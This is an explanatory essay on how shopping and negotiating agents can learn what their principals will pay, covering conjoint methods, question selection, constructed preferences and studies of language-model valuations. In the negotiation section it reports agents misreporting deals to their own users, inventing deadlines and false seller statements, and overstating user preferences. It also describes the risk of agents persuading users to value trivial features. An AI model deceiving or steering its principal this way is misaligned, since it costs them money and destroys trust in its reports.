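| 16 | $25 | 50% | $50 | $18 |
| 64 | $12.50 | 80% | $56 | $11 |

Four answers barely improve on the population average in this example. Most of what the agent knows at that point comes from other people.

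Data from the population can also help the agent estimate preferences for features it never asked about. Allenby and colleagues describe a bank that surveyed 946 customers by telephone about credit cards. To keep the questions simple, each customer compared between 13 and 17 pairs of cards that differed in only two features. No customer saw every feature, and someone who had traded interest rates against annual fees didn't choose between rebates and credit lines. The model used patterns across customers to fill these gaps. For example, people who cared more about a low annual fee tended to mind less if the bank was in another state.

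*Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* tested the method with fewer answers by randomly deleting some from a complete survey. The method still produced estimates for individuals when each person had fewer answers than there were values to estimate, which ordinary regression cannot do.

These estimates are still rough for any one person. Allenby and colleagues plot the range of plausible values for one randomly chosen customer, and for some features it extends well above and below zero. They warn that using only the best estimate leads to overconfident predictions. An agent should keep the whole range and use it to decide when to check with its principal.

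This method helps people with unusual tastes least. Suppose a traveller is very sensitive to noise and would pay $150 for noise cancelling. In the example above, even if the traveller's four answers correctly pointed to $150, the agent would estimate only $62, because so few people value the feature that highly. After 16 answers, its estimate would still be only $95. The method can have a smaller error on average and still serve this traveller badly, so an agent should let its principal say outright that a feature matters unusually much to them.

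The agent also needs data from a population to form its starting guesses. A company with millions of users has this data, but an agent running on the traveller's own computer may not. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explores using language-model "digital twins" of customers as respondents in conjoint studies. These could be a cheap source of starting guesses, but language models' choices can also reflect the models' own preferences, which researchers measure with the same logit model.

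### Choosing each question from the previous answers

Even without data from other buyers, the agent can ask better questions. Sawtooth Software, which makes conjoint software, developed an early method that adapted later questions to a person's earlier answers. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), Toubia, Hauser and Simester used a geometric method to adapt the questions.

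The values the traveller places on noise cancelling and the longer battery can be plotted as a point in a rectangle. The width covers every plausible value of noise cancelling, from $0 to $120, and the height covers every plausible value of the longer battery, from $0 to $60. Each question corresponds to a line through the rectangle, and the answer shows which side the point is on. A good question splits the remaining area roughly in half, so that both answers are about equally likely. It also cuts across the area's longest dimension, where the agent knows least.

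Here is a simplified version for a traveller who values noise cancelling at $50 and the battery at $20. In each question, the traveller chooses between two pairs that are otherwise identical.

| Question | Answer | Noise cancelling is worth | Longer battery is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise cancelling for $60 more? | No | $0–$60 | $0–$60 |
| Longer battery for $30 more? | No | $0–$60 | $0–$30 |
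| Noise cancelling for $30 more? | Yes | $30–$60 | $0–$30 |
| Noise cancelling for $45 more? | Yes | $45–$60 | $0–$30 |
| Longer battery for $15 more? | Yes | $45–$60 | $15–$30 |

After five questions, the midpoints are $52.50 and $22.50, both within $3 of the true values. With more features, the area becomes a many-sided solid called a polyhedron, which gives the method its name. The algorithm finds the solid's centre and approximates its shape with an ellipsoid to find the longest dimensions. It then looks for real products that would cut the solid across those dimensions. Toubia and colleagues' version shows four products at a time, so each answer makes several cuts.

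With this method, one wrong answer permanently rules out the traveller's true value. If the traveller says yes to the first question by mistake, the agent will never consider a value below $60. Such mistakes are likely, because questions that split the remaining area tend to offer two options that the traveller values almost equally. With a price coefficient of −0.02, a traveller who values noise cancelling at $50 would pay $60 more for it 45 percent of the time. They would give all five answers in the table only about 5 percent of the time.

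Toubia and colleagues separate choosing the questions from estimating the values, so a researcher can ask polyhedral questions and then use a method that allows for mistakes. They tested several combinations on 1,000 simulated people who each answered 16 questions, and measured how often the estimates predicted a person's favourite among new products. These are the results for people with widely varying tastes:

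| Simulated people | Estimated from | Polyhedral questions | Random questions | Fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Own answers only | 63.6% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Consistent | Hierarchical Bayes | 62.6% | 62.7% | 59.0% |
| Inconsistent | Own answers only | 53.8% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| Inconsistent | Hierarchical Bayes | 52.7% | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Adaptive questions helped most when people answered consistently and the researcher had no one else's answers to use. With hierarchical Bayes, which uses other people's answers to help estimate each person's preferences, random questions did about as well as adaptive ones. An agent whose maker has good data on other buyers may therefore gain little from adaptive questions, at least by this measure, while an agent without such data could gain quite a lot.

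Real people seem to fall between the two simulated groups in how consistently they answer. When Toubia and colleagues used the polyhedral method in a survey of 354 potential students for an executive education programme, the respondents' average consistency was well above the simulation's low level but only half its high level. The survey had 12 questions about eight features, and 95 percent of those who began this part of it finished. This shows that the method is practical, but the survey didn't test whether it is better than other kinds of question.

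A later paper, *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, describes a method that allows for wrong answers when choosing the next question and can start from what the researcher already believes about people's values. An agent should probably use a similar method, because principals answering questions on a phone will make mistakes.

### Must-have features

In all of these models, enough money can make up for any shortcoming, but in practice it can't make up for failing a requirement such as delivery before the traveller's flight on Friday.

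A logit model estimates the penalty for late delivery badly if the traveller rejects late delivery in every question. The answers fit any sufficiently large penalty, and maximum likelihood pushes the estimate towards infinity. Hierarchical Bayes gives a finite penalty, but its size depends heavily on the assumptions about other people. Suppose the agent settles on a penalty of $100. It finds the full-featured headphones, which it values at $190, for $170 with delivery on Thursday and for $60 with delivery on Saturday. It calculates a surplus of $20 for the first offer and $30 for the second, so it buys the second, which will arrive after the flight.

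The agent should instead ask about requirements first and discard anything that fails them, then use conjoint estimates to choose among what remains.

People may also call something essential when they only like it a lot. A traveller who insists on noise-cancelling headphones might accept an excellent pair without that feature at half the price. If a requirement rules out a much better deal, the agent can mention the deal once and ask whether the requirement still holds.

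### Budget limits and prices that signal quality

A budget limit can make a feature look less valuable than it is. The student who values the headphones at $180 but has only $120 will choose a plain pair at $110 over a noise-cancelling pair at $150, even though noise cancelling is worth $50 to them and costs only $40 extra. An agent that fits a logit model to such choices will conclude that the student cares little about noise cancelling or a great deal about price. It may then pass up noise cancelling even when the student can afford either pair.

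The agent can avoid this by keeping every price in its questions below the limit. If the noise-cancelling pair costs $115 and the plain one $75, the student can afford either, so the answer reflects what the feature is worth to them. The agent won't learn that the student values the whole product at $180, but it won't need that figure until the student has more money.

Price can also act as a sign of quality. If the description says nothing about sound, the traveller may assume that a $200 pair sounds better than a $100 pair. A higher price then both deters and attracts them, and the price coefficient combines the two effects. Suppose the cost alone would give a coefficient of −0.02, and the inference about quality adds 0.008. The researcher estimates −0.012, concludes that noise cancelling is worth $100 instead of $60, and overvalues every other feature by the same two thirds.

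If the traveller infers quality from price strongly enough, the price coefficient becomes positive. Carson and Czajkowski's method would force it to be negative, but wouldn't separate the traveller's dislike of paying more from their inference about quality. Giving the traveller direct evidence of quality, such as test results or reviews, works better because they then have less reason to guess from the price. An agent that can't do that should distrust unusually high valuations from questions with sparse descriptions.

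### How well the estimates predict purchases

Researchers usually test conjoint estimates by holding back some of a person's answers and trying to predict them. Johnson reports such a test with 352 people who chose between televisions. Each question offered five televisions, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| Answers used per person | Correct predictions of individual choices | Average error in predicted market shares |
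|---|---|---|
| 18 | 66.0% | 3.22 |
| 9 | 60.2% | 3.62 |
| 6 | 55.6% | 3.51 |
| 4 | 51.8% | 4.23 |

With four answers from each person, the model predicted half of that person's choices correctly, drawing also on the answers of the other 351 people. Even with 18 answers, it got one choice in three wrong. Its forecasts of market shares lost less accuracy as the number of answers fell, because errors about individual customers can cancel out in the total, but that doesn't help an agent that buys for only one of them.

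Johnson describes another test, in which 80 MBA students chose among three computers at a time. Sawtooth's standard adaptive method predicted 66 percent of choices, and hierarchical Bayes raised this to 69 to 72 percent. When each student had instead rated 22 computers, ordinary regression on that student's own ratings predicted 72 percent and hierarchical Bayes 73.5 percent. Other people's answers add little once a person has given many of their own. Johnson worked for the company that sells this software, but the results agree with the simulations by Toubia and colleagues.

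For an agent, the surplus its principal loses by following the estimates would be a better measure than the hit rate, which counts every wrong prediction equally. If the traveller values two pairs almost equally, choosing the wrong one hardly matters, and those are the choices that a model most often gets wrong.

All these tests also compare survey answers with other survey answers. The evidence on real purchases is mixed. In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden used logit models to predict demand for the San Francisco area's BART rail system before it opened, with considerable success. But those models drew on commuters' actual journeys, and they forecast demand for a whole population. Toubia and colleagues also cite earlier work in which choice-based surveys did well when compared with estimates of market demand.

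The dollar values look less reliable. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that choice-based estimates overstate willingness to pay by an extra 10 percentage points, which would bring the overstatement to about 19 percent for a shopping good like headphones. The $190 estimate for the full-featured pair would then correspond to a real value of about $160. For a specialty good, with an overstatement of about 38 percent, the same estimate would correspond to about $138.

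One plausible explanation is that people care less about money they don't have to spend, which would make the price coefficient too small. Every feature would then be overvalued in the same proportion, so comparisons between features would still be sound. The agent could trust that noise cancelling is worth three times as much as the longer battery, but should reduce both dollar figures before paying extra for either. Ariely and colleagues' anchoring results also suggest that relative values are more reliable, since the ratio between two products' prices was much steadier than the difference.

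An agent is in a better position than a survey company to ask about real purchases. It can find two pairs of headphones that are for sale, show them to the traveller and buy the pair they choose, so the traveller has a good reason to think about the price. But most people buy headphones once every few years, so the agent would have to learn mostly from hypothetical questions.

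## Choosing what to ask and when to stop

Hypothetical questions take up the traveller's time, and many of the answers would make no difference to what the agent buys. The agent needs a way to decide which questions are worth asking and when it has enough information to buy. The standard approach is to compare the burden of answering a question with the question's value of information, which is how much asking it is expected to improve the final decision.

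### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent has found headphones for $150. They are worth $120 to the traveller if used only for one flight, and $220 if also worn at work. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. The headphones are therefore worth $170 on average, so buying them at once yields an expected surplus of $20.

If the agent asks first, it buys only when the headphones are worth $220. The traveller then gains $70 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $35 on average. The question is therefore worth up to $15 of the traveller's time. For an uncertain value *v* and a price *p*,

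value of information = E[max(*v* − *p*, 0)] − max(E[*v*] − *p*, 0)

where E means the average over the possibilities. The agent gets the average before the minus sign if it learns *v* and then decides, and the amount after it if it decides without asking.

| Price | Expected surplus without asking | Expected surplus after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $60 | $60 | $0 |
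| $130 | $40 | $45 | $5 |
| $150 | $20 | $35 | $15 |
| $170 | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| $190 | $0 | $15 | $15 |
| $230 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent is equally unsure about the traveller in every row, but at $110 and $230 no answer would change its decision, so an agent that asked whenever it was unsure would ask far too often. The question is worth most at $170, where the agent has no reason to prefer buying to passing.

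These figures assume that the traveller answers correctly, and people are often wrong about how much they will use something. The question at $150 is worth only $5 if one answer in five is wrong, and nothing if three in ten are. At that higher error rate, the agent would still value the headphones at $150 on average after hearing that the traveller wants them for just one flight, so it might as well buy them without asking.

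### Choosing questions with a prior

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) built a method around this idea in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Their example was prenatal testing, which can detect Down's syndrome but carries a risk of miscarriage. The best choice depends heavily on how the patient feels about each of more than 70 possible outcomes, and finding that out exactly for even one outcome takes a series of difficult questions.

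The program starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what the patient's values might be, which can come from a database of other patients. It finds the best decision given that distribution and estimates how much the patient would lose on average by following it instead of the decision that is truly best for them. If the expected loss is small enough, the program stops and recommends that decision. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and repeats.

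The program can leave most of the patient's values vague, because it needs a more precise value only when the decision depends on it. Chajewska and colleagues also show that, when the values are independent of one another, the best yes-or-no question about an outcome is always whether its value is above a point where the best decision changes. For headphones offered at $150, this means asking whether they are worth more than $150 to the traveller.

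An agent that looks only one question ahead can undervalue questions that are useful together, though. Suppose a $150 pair of headphones is worth $190 to the traveller if they don't wear glasses and have room for a bulky case, and only $100 otherwise. The agent thinks each condition has an even chance of holding, so the headphones are worth about $123 on average and it should pass. Learning that one condition holds raises the average to $145, which is still too low. Neither question could change the decision on its own, so each has a value of zero. But an agent that asked both would find a $40 surplus one time in four, so the two questions together are worth $10.

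*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) deals with this by treating the whole conversation as a single decision problem. At each step the program can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make the final decision. A question's value depends on the best course of action that could follow, including further questions, and the calculation allows for wrong answers. This is hard to compute because a person's values can lie anywhere in a continuous range, so Boutilier approximates it in advance to let the program respond quickly. An easier option for an agent that talks to its principal in ordinary language is to ask about glasses and luggage in the same message.

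### Minimax regret

An agent without a prior can instead use minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the agent knows only that the $150 headphones are worth between $120 and $220 to the traveller. The traveller could lose at most $30 if the agent buys them and forgo at most $70 if it passes, so the agent buys. If a possible loss of $30 is too much, it asks another question first.

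Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define the maximum regret of an option *x* as

MR(*x*) = max over *u* in *U*, and over *x*′, of [*u*(*x*′) − *u*(*x*)]

Here *U* is the set of valuations that fit everything the agent has learned, and *x*′ is any other available option. For each *x*, the agent finds the valuation and the alternative that make *x* look worst, then chooses the *x* whose worst case is mildest.

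The agent can also use the rule to decide when to stop asking. Earlier, five questions narrowed down what noise cancelling and a longer battery are worth to the traveller. Suppose the agent knows that a basic pair is worth $110 to them and is choosing between a noise-cancelling pair with the 20-hour battery at $140 and one with the 30-hour battery at $170. If the traveller refuses to pay $30 more for the longer battery, the 20-hour pair must be at least as good a buy. If they also agree to pay $30 more for noise cancelling, the 20-hour pair must be worth at least $140 to them. Those two answers reduce the maximum regret to zero. The other three questions made the agent's estimates more precise but had no effect on the purchase.

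Boutilier and colleagues found a similar difference in their tests. One strategy always halved the largest remaining uncertainty, much as the polyhedral method does. Another limited the questions to values that mattered to the current best choice, and it worked much better.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each possibility is. If nine travellers in ten valued the headphones at $120 and the tenth at $220, buying at $150 would lose $20 on average, yet an agent following the rule would still buy. Adding a third product can also reverse the agent's choice between the first two, even if it doesn't choose the third. Boutilier and colleagues accept that probabilities may be better when a good prior exists, but argue that bounds on someone's values are often much easier to find. They also report that some companies using automated elicitation for procurement want a guaranteed limit on how much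 money they have missed out on, which a good average result doesn't provide.

Doing without probabilities is harder when choosing questions. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, point out that an agent can get stuck if it judges each question by its less helpful answer, because every question may have one answer that doesn't reduce the maximum regret. The strategy that did best in their experiments weights the answers by how likely they are, so it needs some probabilities.

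An agent whose maker has data on other buyers should probably use a prior to choose its questions. Before an expensive purchase, it can still calculate the maximum regret to check how badly wrong the prior could be.

### Rationing interruptions

Most language-model agents don't do these calculations explicitly. A simpler approach is to limit how many questions they may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on simulated customer-service and shopping tasks. Each agent had an interruption budget of one, two or three messages asking the user for something. Exchanges that the task's rules required did not count against this budget, so a compulsory approval before payment would not reduce it.

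Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the user's attention the questions took. Every message counted as at least one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, for instance because the answer was on the product page. Another model scored the messages. As a check, two people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the higher-scoring conversation more tiring in 75 percent of their answers. However, they were reading transcripts, not being interrupted at work themselves.

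For the shopping task, the researchers adapted WebShop, a simulated online shop. The user, played by a language model, opened with a vague request such as "Find me milks & creams" and was told to reveal the dietary requirements, package size and price limit only if the agent asked about them. WebShop then scored the purchase against the full list of requirements. Here "gain from asking" means the improvement in score over an agent that could not ask questions.

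| Messages allowed | Attention cost saved, all tasks | Gain from asking kept, all tasks | Gain from asking kept, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% | 93% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% | 101% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% | 96% |

The gain from asking is a better measure of the limits' effect than the paper's headline figure, which is the 86 to 94 percent of the total score that agents kept under the budgets. Agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score, so the headline figure makes the loss look smaller.

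In WebShop, agents limited to one message did nearly as well as agents with no limit. This is partly because one message could contain several questions, all of which the shopper would answer, and partly because agents with no limit sent only 1.28 messages per purchase. Each shopper had about seven hidden requirements, and even the agents with no limit discovered only 31 percent of them. The bigger problem in shopping therefore seems to be that agents ask for too little information. Visa's benchmark also suggests this, since models that uncovered more of the shopper's needs passed more often.

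The study also tried a version of value of information. The model listed up to five interpretations of what the user might want, gave each a probability, and predicted how various questions would change those probabilities. With three GPT models on the same budget, this method scored 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale than the plain budget did for the same demand on the user's attention. This is weak evidence against value of information, because the method rated questions by how much the answers would change the model's probabilities, even if the change wouldn't improve the purchase. The model's estimates of a question's value were also unrelated to the separate judge's scores.

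Checking each question against a record of what the user had already said worked better overall and cut attention cost by a further 13 percent. In WebShop, however, it led the agent to treat the fact that trousers came in several waist sizes as a reason not to ask which size the shopper wanted. When the researchers required a proper reason for dropping a question, the average score of three GPT models rose from 40.0 to 45.2.

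The right attention budget depends on the model. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as many points per unit of attention as any of the other six models, so it makes sense to let them ask more. The right budget probably also depends on the person, but all the users here were simulated.

An agent can sometimes resolve its uncertainty without asking its principal. *Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) imagines a market in which agents buy verified facts about products. An agent looking for a used car might pay £0.25 for a summary of a car's service history and later put £20 towards an independent inspection, while one buying a £20 engine belt would spend a few pence. At each step, the agent would weigh the price of another fact against the inconvenience of asking a person. No such market exists yet on the scale the paper describes, and it would supply only facts about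 products, so an agent couldn't learn from it how much its principal minds an unreliable car.

### When the principal has no answer yet

The calculations so far assume that the traveller already values the headphones at a definite amount, and that a question reveals it. Many psychologists doubt this. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews two decades of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while being asked about them. Ways of asking that should be equivalent can produce systematically different answers, and stated prices shift easily towards an anchor.

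*The Construction of Preference* compares three views of value to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, as people might report an existing value they perceive imperfectly. The second calls them as they are. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and Slovic thinks the research fits this view best.

People without a settled price in mind may still be able to report what they value. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, say that people work out specific preferences from more basic values. A traveller who can't put a price on longer battery life may still know that they hate running out of power on a journey. Carenini and Poole, in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, discussed what this means for AI systems that elicit preferences, and noted that decision analysts had begun to start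 from people's values instead of the available options. An agent could do the same by asking what the headphones are for before asking about any feature.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turn the objection into CoPref, a model of how shoppers form preferences. It borrows three categories of product feature from economics. Shoppers can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples of an experience feature first, as the traveller might with the look of different headphones. They need an explanation of a credence feature. Few people could say which audio codec they want, for example, until they learn that a codec is the method a device uses to compress sound. The same feature can belong to different categories for different people.

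In a small study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features one at a time. For each feature, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent after an explanation. The study shows that help makes people willing to answer, but not whether it would have made them happier with the sweater.

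### The CoShop benchmark

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated users who behave as CoPref describes. Each user is based on a real customer, and the right answer is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. At the start, the user knows only a few of their preferences. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features they have formed a preference about. To succeed, the agent must find the right item and leave the user able to recognise it.

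The highest score any of the five models reached in a category was 56 percent, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. GPT-4.1 mini had the top scores for films, at 46 percent, and books, at 20 percent. The stronger models had more trouble drawing out the user's preferences than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 percent when it received the full preferences at the start, and 27.6 percent when it had to draw them out. None of the five is among the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

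The models relied heavily on questions, typically asking between six and ten. They showed a few examples but hardly ever explained a technical feature. Their instructions included a summary of the theory, so they had been told that explanations might help. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the user to confirm something they had already said clearly. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 percent with users who could answer any question about their preferences, but only 27.7 percent with CoPref users, who sometimes needed examples or explanations first.

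When the researchers replaced the agent's descriptions of its example items with full lists of their features, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36 to 46 percent. Unlike a simulated user, a real shopper would probably get bored and stop reading a list of dozens of features, so an agent would have to choose which ones to mention. That choice would give it some influence over what the shopper ends up wanting.

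### Teaching without steering

Suppose the traveller would pay $150 for a pair of headphones. The agent explains that they support a better audio codec, and the traveller is now willing to pay $190. If the price is $170, the purchase gives the traveller a surplus of $20 under the new valuation but a loss of $20 under the old one.

The right valuation depends on whether the traveller's phone supports the codec and whether they can hear the difference. If both are true, the agent has taught them something useful. If not, it has talked them into spending $20 more than the headphones were worth to them. Asking the traveller won't show which happened, because they would say they were willing to pay $190 in both cases. Their opinion after a month of using the headphones would be better evidence.

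CoShop can't detect this problem. Each simulated user's preferences come from an item fixed before the conversation starts, so an agent's explanation can reveal a preference but never change it. The benchmark rewards agents for raising more features and can't penalise them for making a trivial feature sound important. Training on it could therefore make agents very good at persuading users to value such features.

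The agent can steer the traveller even without a bad motive, because it has to put some example first and leave some features out, and those choices can affect what the traveller wants. Sellers may also try to exploit this. Ventirozos and Shardlow warn that an agent has to resist product listings designed to distort its picture of the person it buys for.

An agent can reduce the risk by explaining what a feature does in use, whether this particular traveller is likely to notice it, and when a cheaper pair would do as well. It should also keep a record of what the traveller wanted before it explained anything. The memory in Zhang and colleagues' study stores the user's own words separately from facts the agent has looked up, so that the agent doesn't confuse them. With a similar record, the traveller could see that the agent mentioned codecs first.

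### Consulting the principal during a deal

Agents also have to decide whether to keep consulting their principals once bargaining starts. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, using a framework called PRESENT. They ran 11,200 negotiations covering seven games and eight models, with another language model playing the user. The games included selling a bike, agreeing a service contract and dividing camping supplies.

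The agent had to learn the user's preferences by talking to them. It could consult the user before and during the negotiation, and needed their consent to the final deal. In the comparison condition there was no user, and the agent received a full description of the preferences at the start.

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Games in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
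| Consulted throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Consulted only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Present but gave only neutral replies | −0.3% | 8.6% |

An opening consultation produced about half the gain. If these averages held for a purchase that would otherwise leave the traveller with $40 of surplus, the opening consultation would be worth about $2.80 and the later ones another $2.70. For headphones, gains that small might barely justify interrupting the traveller.

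The gain also varied by game. Payouts rose by 36 percent in a simple game of haggling over one price, but didn't change significantly in the two games where players divided several kinds of item, even though knowing how someone trades one thing against another helps most in those games. Consultation seems to have made agents bargain harder more than it improved their understanding of trade-offs. Agents with a user made smaller concessions in most games and averaged 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents without one.

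Some of this toughness came from misrepresenting the user's preferences. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. Agents presented flexible preferences as fixed in 17 percent of negotiations with a user, compared with 3 percent of those without one, and this was only weakly related to the payout.

The agents also misled the people they were working for. The most common problem, in 13 percent of games, was misreporting the negotiation. One agent urged its user to accept a deal because the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Others invented deadlines or claimed to have made offers they hadn't. This behaviour did not measurably increase payouts, so it looks more like a malfunction than a strategy.

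The misconduct rate ranged from 1.6 percent of games for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9 percent. A language model identified the misconduct. Real users might be better or worse than simulated ones at catching it, but they would have trouble in this set-up because the user could not see what the two agents said to each other.

Consulting the principal can do harm if the agent's report is false. If the agent falsely says the seller won't go below $165, the traveller may accept that price when $150 was available. When an agent asks its principal to approve an offer, the software should therefore show the seller's messages next to the agent's account of them.

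## Inferring valuations from past purchases and profiles

An agent can learn something about what its principal will pay from their order history before asking them anything. The principal spent real money on those orders, so hypothetical bias doesn't arise, and the agent can read them without taking up the principal's attention. But an order history is easy to misread because it usually leaves out the offers the principal turned down and the reasons for each purchase.

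### Bounds from purchases and refusals

If the traveller bought a pair of headphones for $140, the pair was worth at least $140 to them at the time. Economists call this revealed preference. A refusal can give an upper bound, but only if the traveller saw the offer, could afford it and knew of no better offer. If they left a pair at $190 because a similar one cost $150, the refusal shows only that the first pair wasn't worth $40 more to them than the second.

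Here are three observations an agent might find about the same model of headphones:

| Observation | What it implies | Range so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a pair for $140, since lost | Worth at least $140 | $140 or more |
| Opened the page at $220 and left | Worth at most $220 | $140–$220 |
| Opened an offer at $190 and declined | Worth at most $190 | $140–$190 |

The traveller's true value is $180, and the middle of the range is $165. If prices are equally likely to fall anywhere from $100 to $300, an agent using $165 instead of $180 would cost the traveller only about 56 cents on average.

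Suppose a shop also emailed an offer of $150, which the traveller never opened. An agent that counted this as a refusal would narrow the range to $140–$150 and estimate $145. It would be more confident in this estimate, but its expected loss would rise to about $3.

People don't choose consistently, so even good bounds are not strict. After a single refusal, the agent should treat high valuations as less likely without ruling them out.

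Order history also becomes less reliable evidence once the agent does the buying. If the agent pays $170 for the headphones because it thinks they are worth $180 to its principal, the purchase reflects only the agent's own guess. An agent that later treated this purchase as evidence of the principal's valuation would be using its guess to confirm itself. It should mark the purchases it made alone, and learn from the ones its principal approved, returned or complained about.

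### Purchases that mislead

Suppose the history also contains a $300 pair, bought last December as a present for the traveller's sister. An agent that doesn't know it was a present would infer that the traveller values headphones at $300 or more, which contradicts the refusals at $190 and $220. That contradiction gives the agent a reason to look for an explanation, such as a different delivery address. Without the two refusals, the agent might start paying up to $300.

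Sales cause the opposite error. If someone buys an item on sale for $90, the agent can infer that it was worth at least $90 to them, but that is nearly useless if they would have paid $180. An agent that treats the price paid as the value will mistake a patient shopper for one who is unwilling to pay more. Sales can also make refusals misleading. Someone who stocks up on coffee at half price may ignore it at full price for weeks because they still have plenty.

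Bounds also go out of date when income changes. The student who could spend only $120 may have refused many things they would buy after a year in a good job. After a pay cut, old purchases become unreliable because the person may no longer be willing to pay those prices.

Sometimes a purchase benefits someone other than the account holder, or someone else pays for it. A family may share one account. A consultant who stays in $400 hotel rooms at a client's expense might look for something at $120 on holiday.

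### What a short history is worth

Purchase histories are still useful, at least for things people buy often. Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, measured how much a retailer could earn by using them to tailor coupons to each household. The gain from tailored coupons was 50 percent larger than the gain from sending everyone the same coupon when the retailer had observed a single purchase, and 2.5 times as large when it had a fairly short history.

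*Optimal Price Targeting* (Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal, 2021) returned to the question with supermarket data on mayonnaise and a wider range of models. Purchase histories again improved profits a great deal, while demographic information added little. Several machine-learning models that used only household demographics were less profitable than giving every household the same coupon. The most profitable model was a hierarchical logit, of the kind used in conjoint analysis. How well a model predicted purchases was almost unrelated to how much profit it made. This is another reason to judge an agent by its principal's surplus rather than by how accurately it predicts purchases.

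These are gains to the seller, but an agent could use the same information to benefit the buyer. It will have less data on headphones than on mayonnaise, which a household buys repeatedly at different prices.

### Language models and hotel rooms

An agent built on a language model may skip the statistics and put a few past choices, or a short description of the principal, into its instructions. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested how this changes what a model will pay.

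Researchers told each model that a user relied on it for every decision, then gave it 240 choices between two hotel rooms. The rooms differed in view, floor, access to a club lounge, minibar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (about US$210 to US$420). They fitted a logit model to the answers and worked out what each feature was worth to the language model.

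They tried seven models and dropped the four smaller ones, which tended to pick whichever room came first, made choices that the rooms' features couldn't explain, or seemed to favor higher prices. The table compares the remaining three models' valuations, made without any information about the user, with those from a 2015 study of real guests by Masiero, Heo and Pan. All values are in Hong Kong dollars.

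| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Better minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than the guests did, and the club and free cancellation more. Reusens and colleagues treat the guests' choices as a benchmark, not as the right answer, which is sensible because the guests were choosing rooms at one Hong Kong hotel a decade earlier. The models' valuations also aren't very stable. Swapping the order of the two rooms raised GPT-4o's value for the view from HK$116 to HK$365, and removing breakfast and cocktails from the club's description roughly halved what the models would pay for it.

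The researchers then added one or three artificial past choices, in which the imaginary user had always taken the cheaper room, always taken the more expensive one, or done a mixture. Three expensive choices multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Three cheap choices generally lowered the models' valuations, though not for every feature. A single choice had less consistent effects. One clear-cut cheap choice lowered every valuation for Llama and Gemini, but raised all of GPT-4o's except the one for the minibar.

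These shifts are very large for so little evidence. In the earlier hierarchical Bayes example, four answers moved the agent's estimate only a fifth of the way from the population average towards the traveller's own answers. The artificial histories explain some of the difference, because a user who always takes the more expensive of two random rooms, even when it is the worse one, does seem indifferent to money. A real guest's three choices would probably be less extreme, but an agent that reacted this strongly could still mistake one expensive holiday for a general taste for luxury.

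### Personas

Reusens and colleagues also tried describing the user. One persona was a business traveler whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The other was a student who wanted to travel the world on as small a budget as possible. The next table shows what club access was worth in each case, in Hong Kong dollars.

| | No description | Student | Business traveller |
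|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 | −190 | 9,746 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 | 160 | 12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 | No estimate | 92,562 |
| Hotel guests | 437 | 411 (all leisure guests) | 513 (business guests) |

For the student, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time, so its answers don't show what it would pay for anything else. The other two did so in more than 95 percent of the dilemmas. The HK$92,562 isn't a meaningful amount either, since no two rooms differed by more than HK$1,600. It comes from a price coefficient close to zero, which means that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices. When the researchers also gave the business traveller three expensive past choices, Gemini chose as if a high price itself made a room more attractive.

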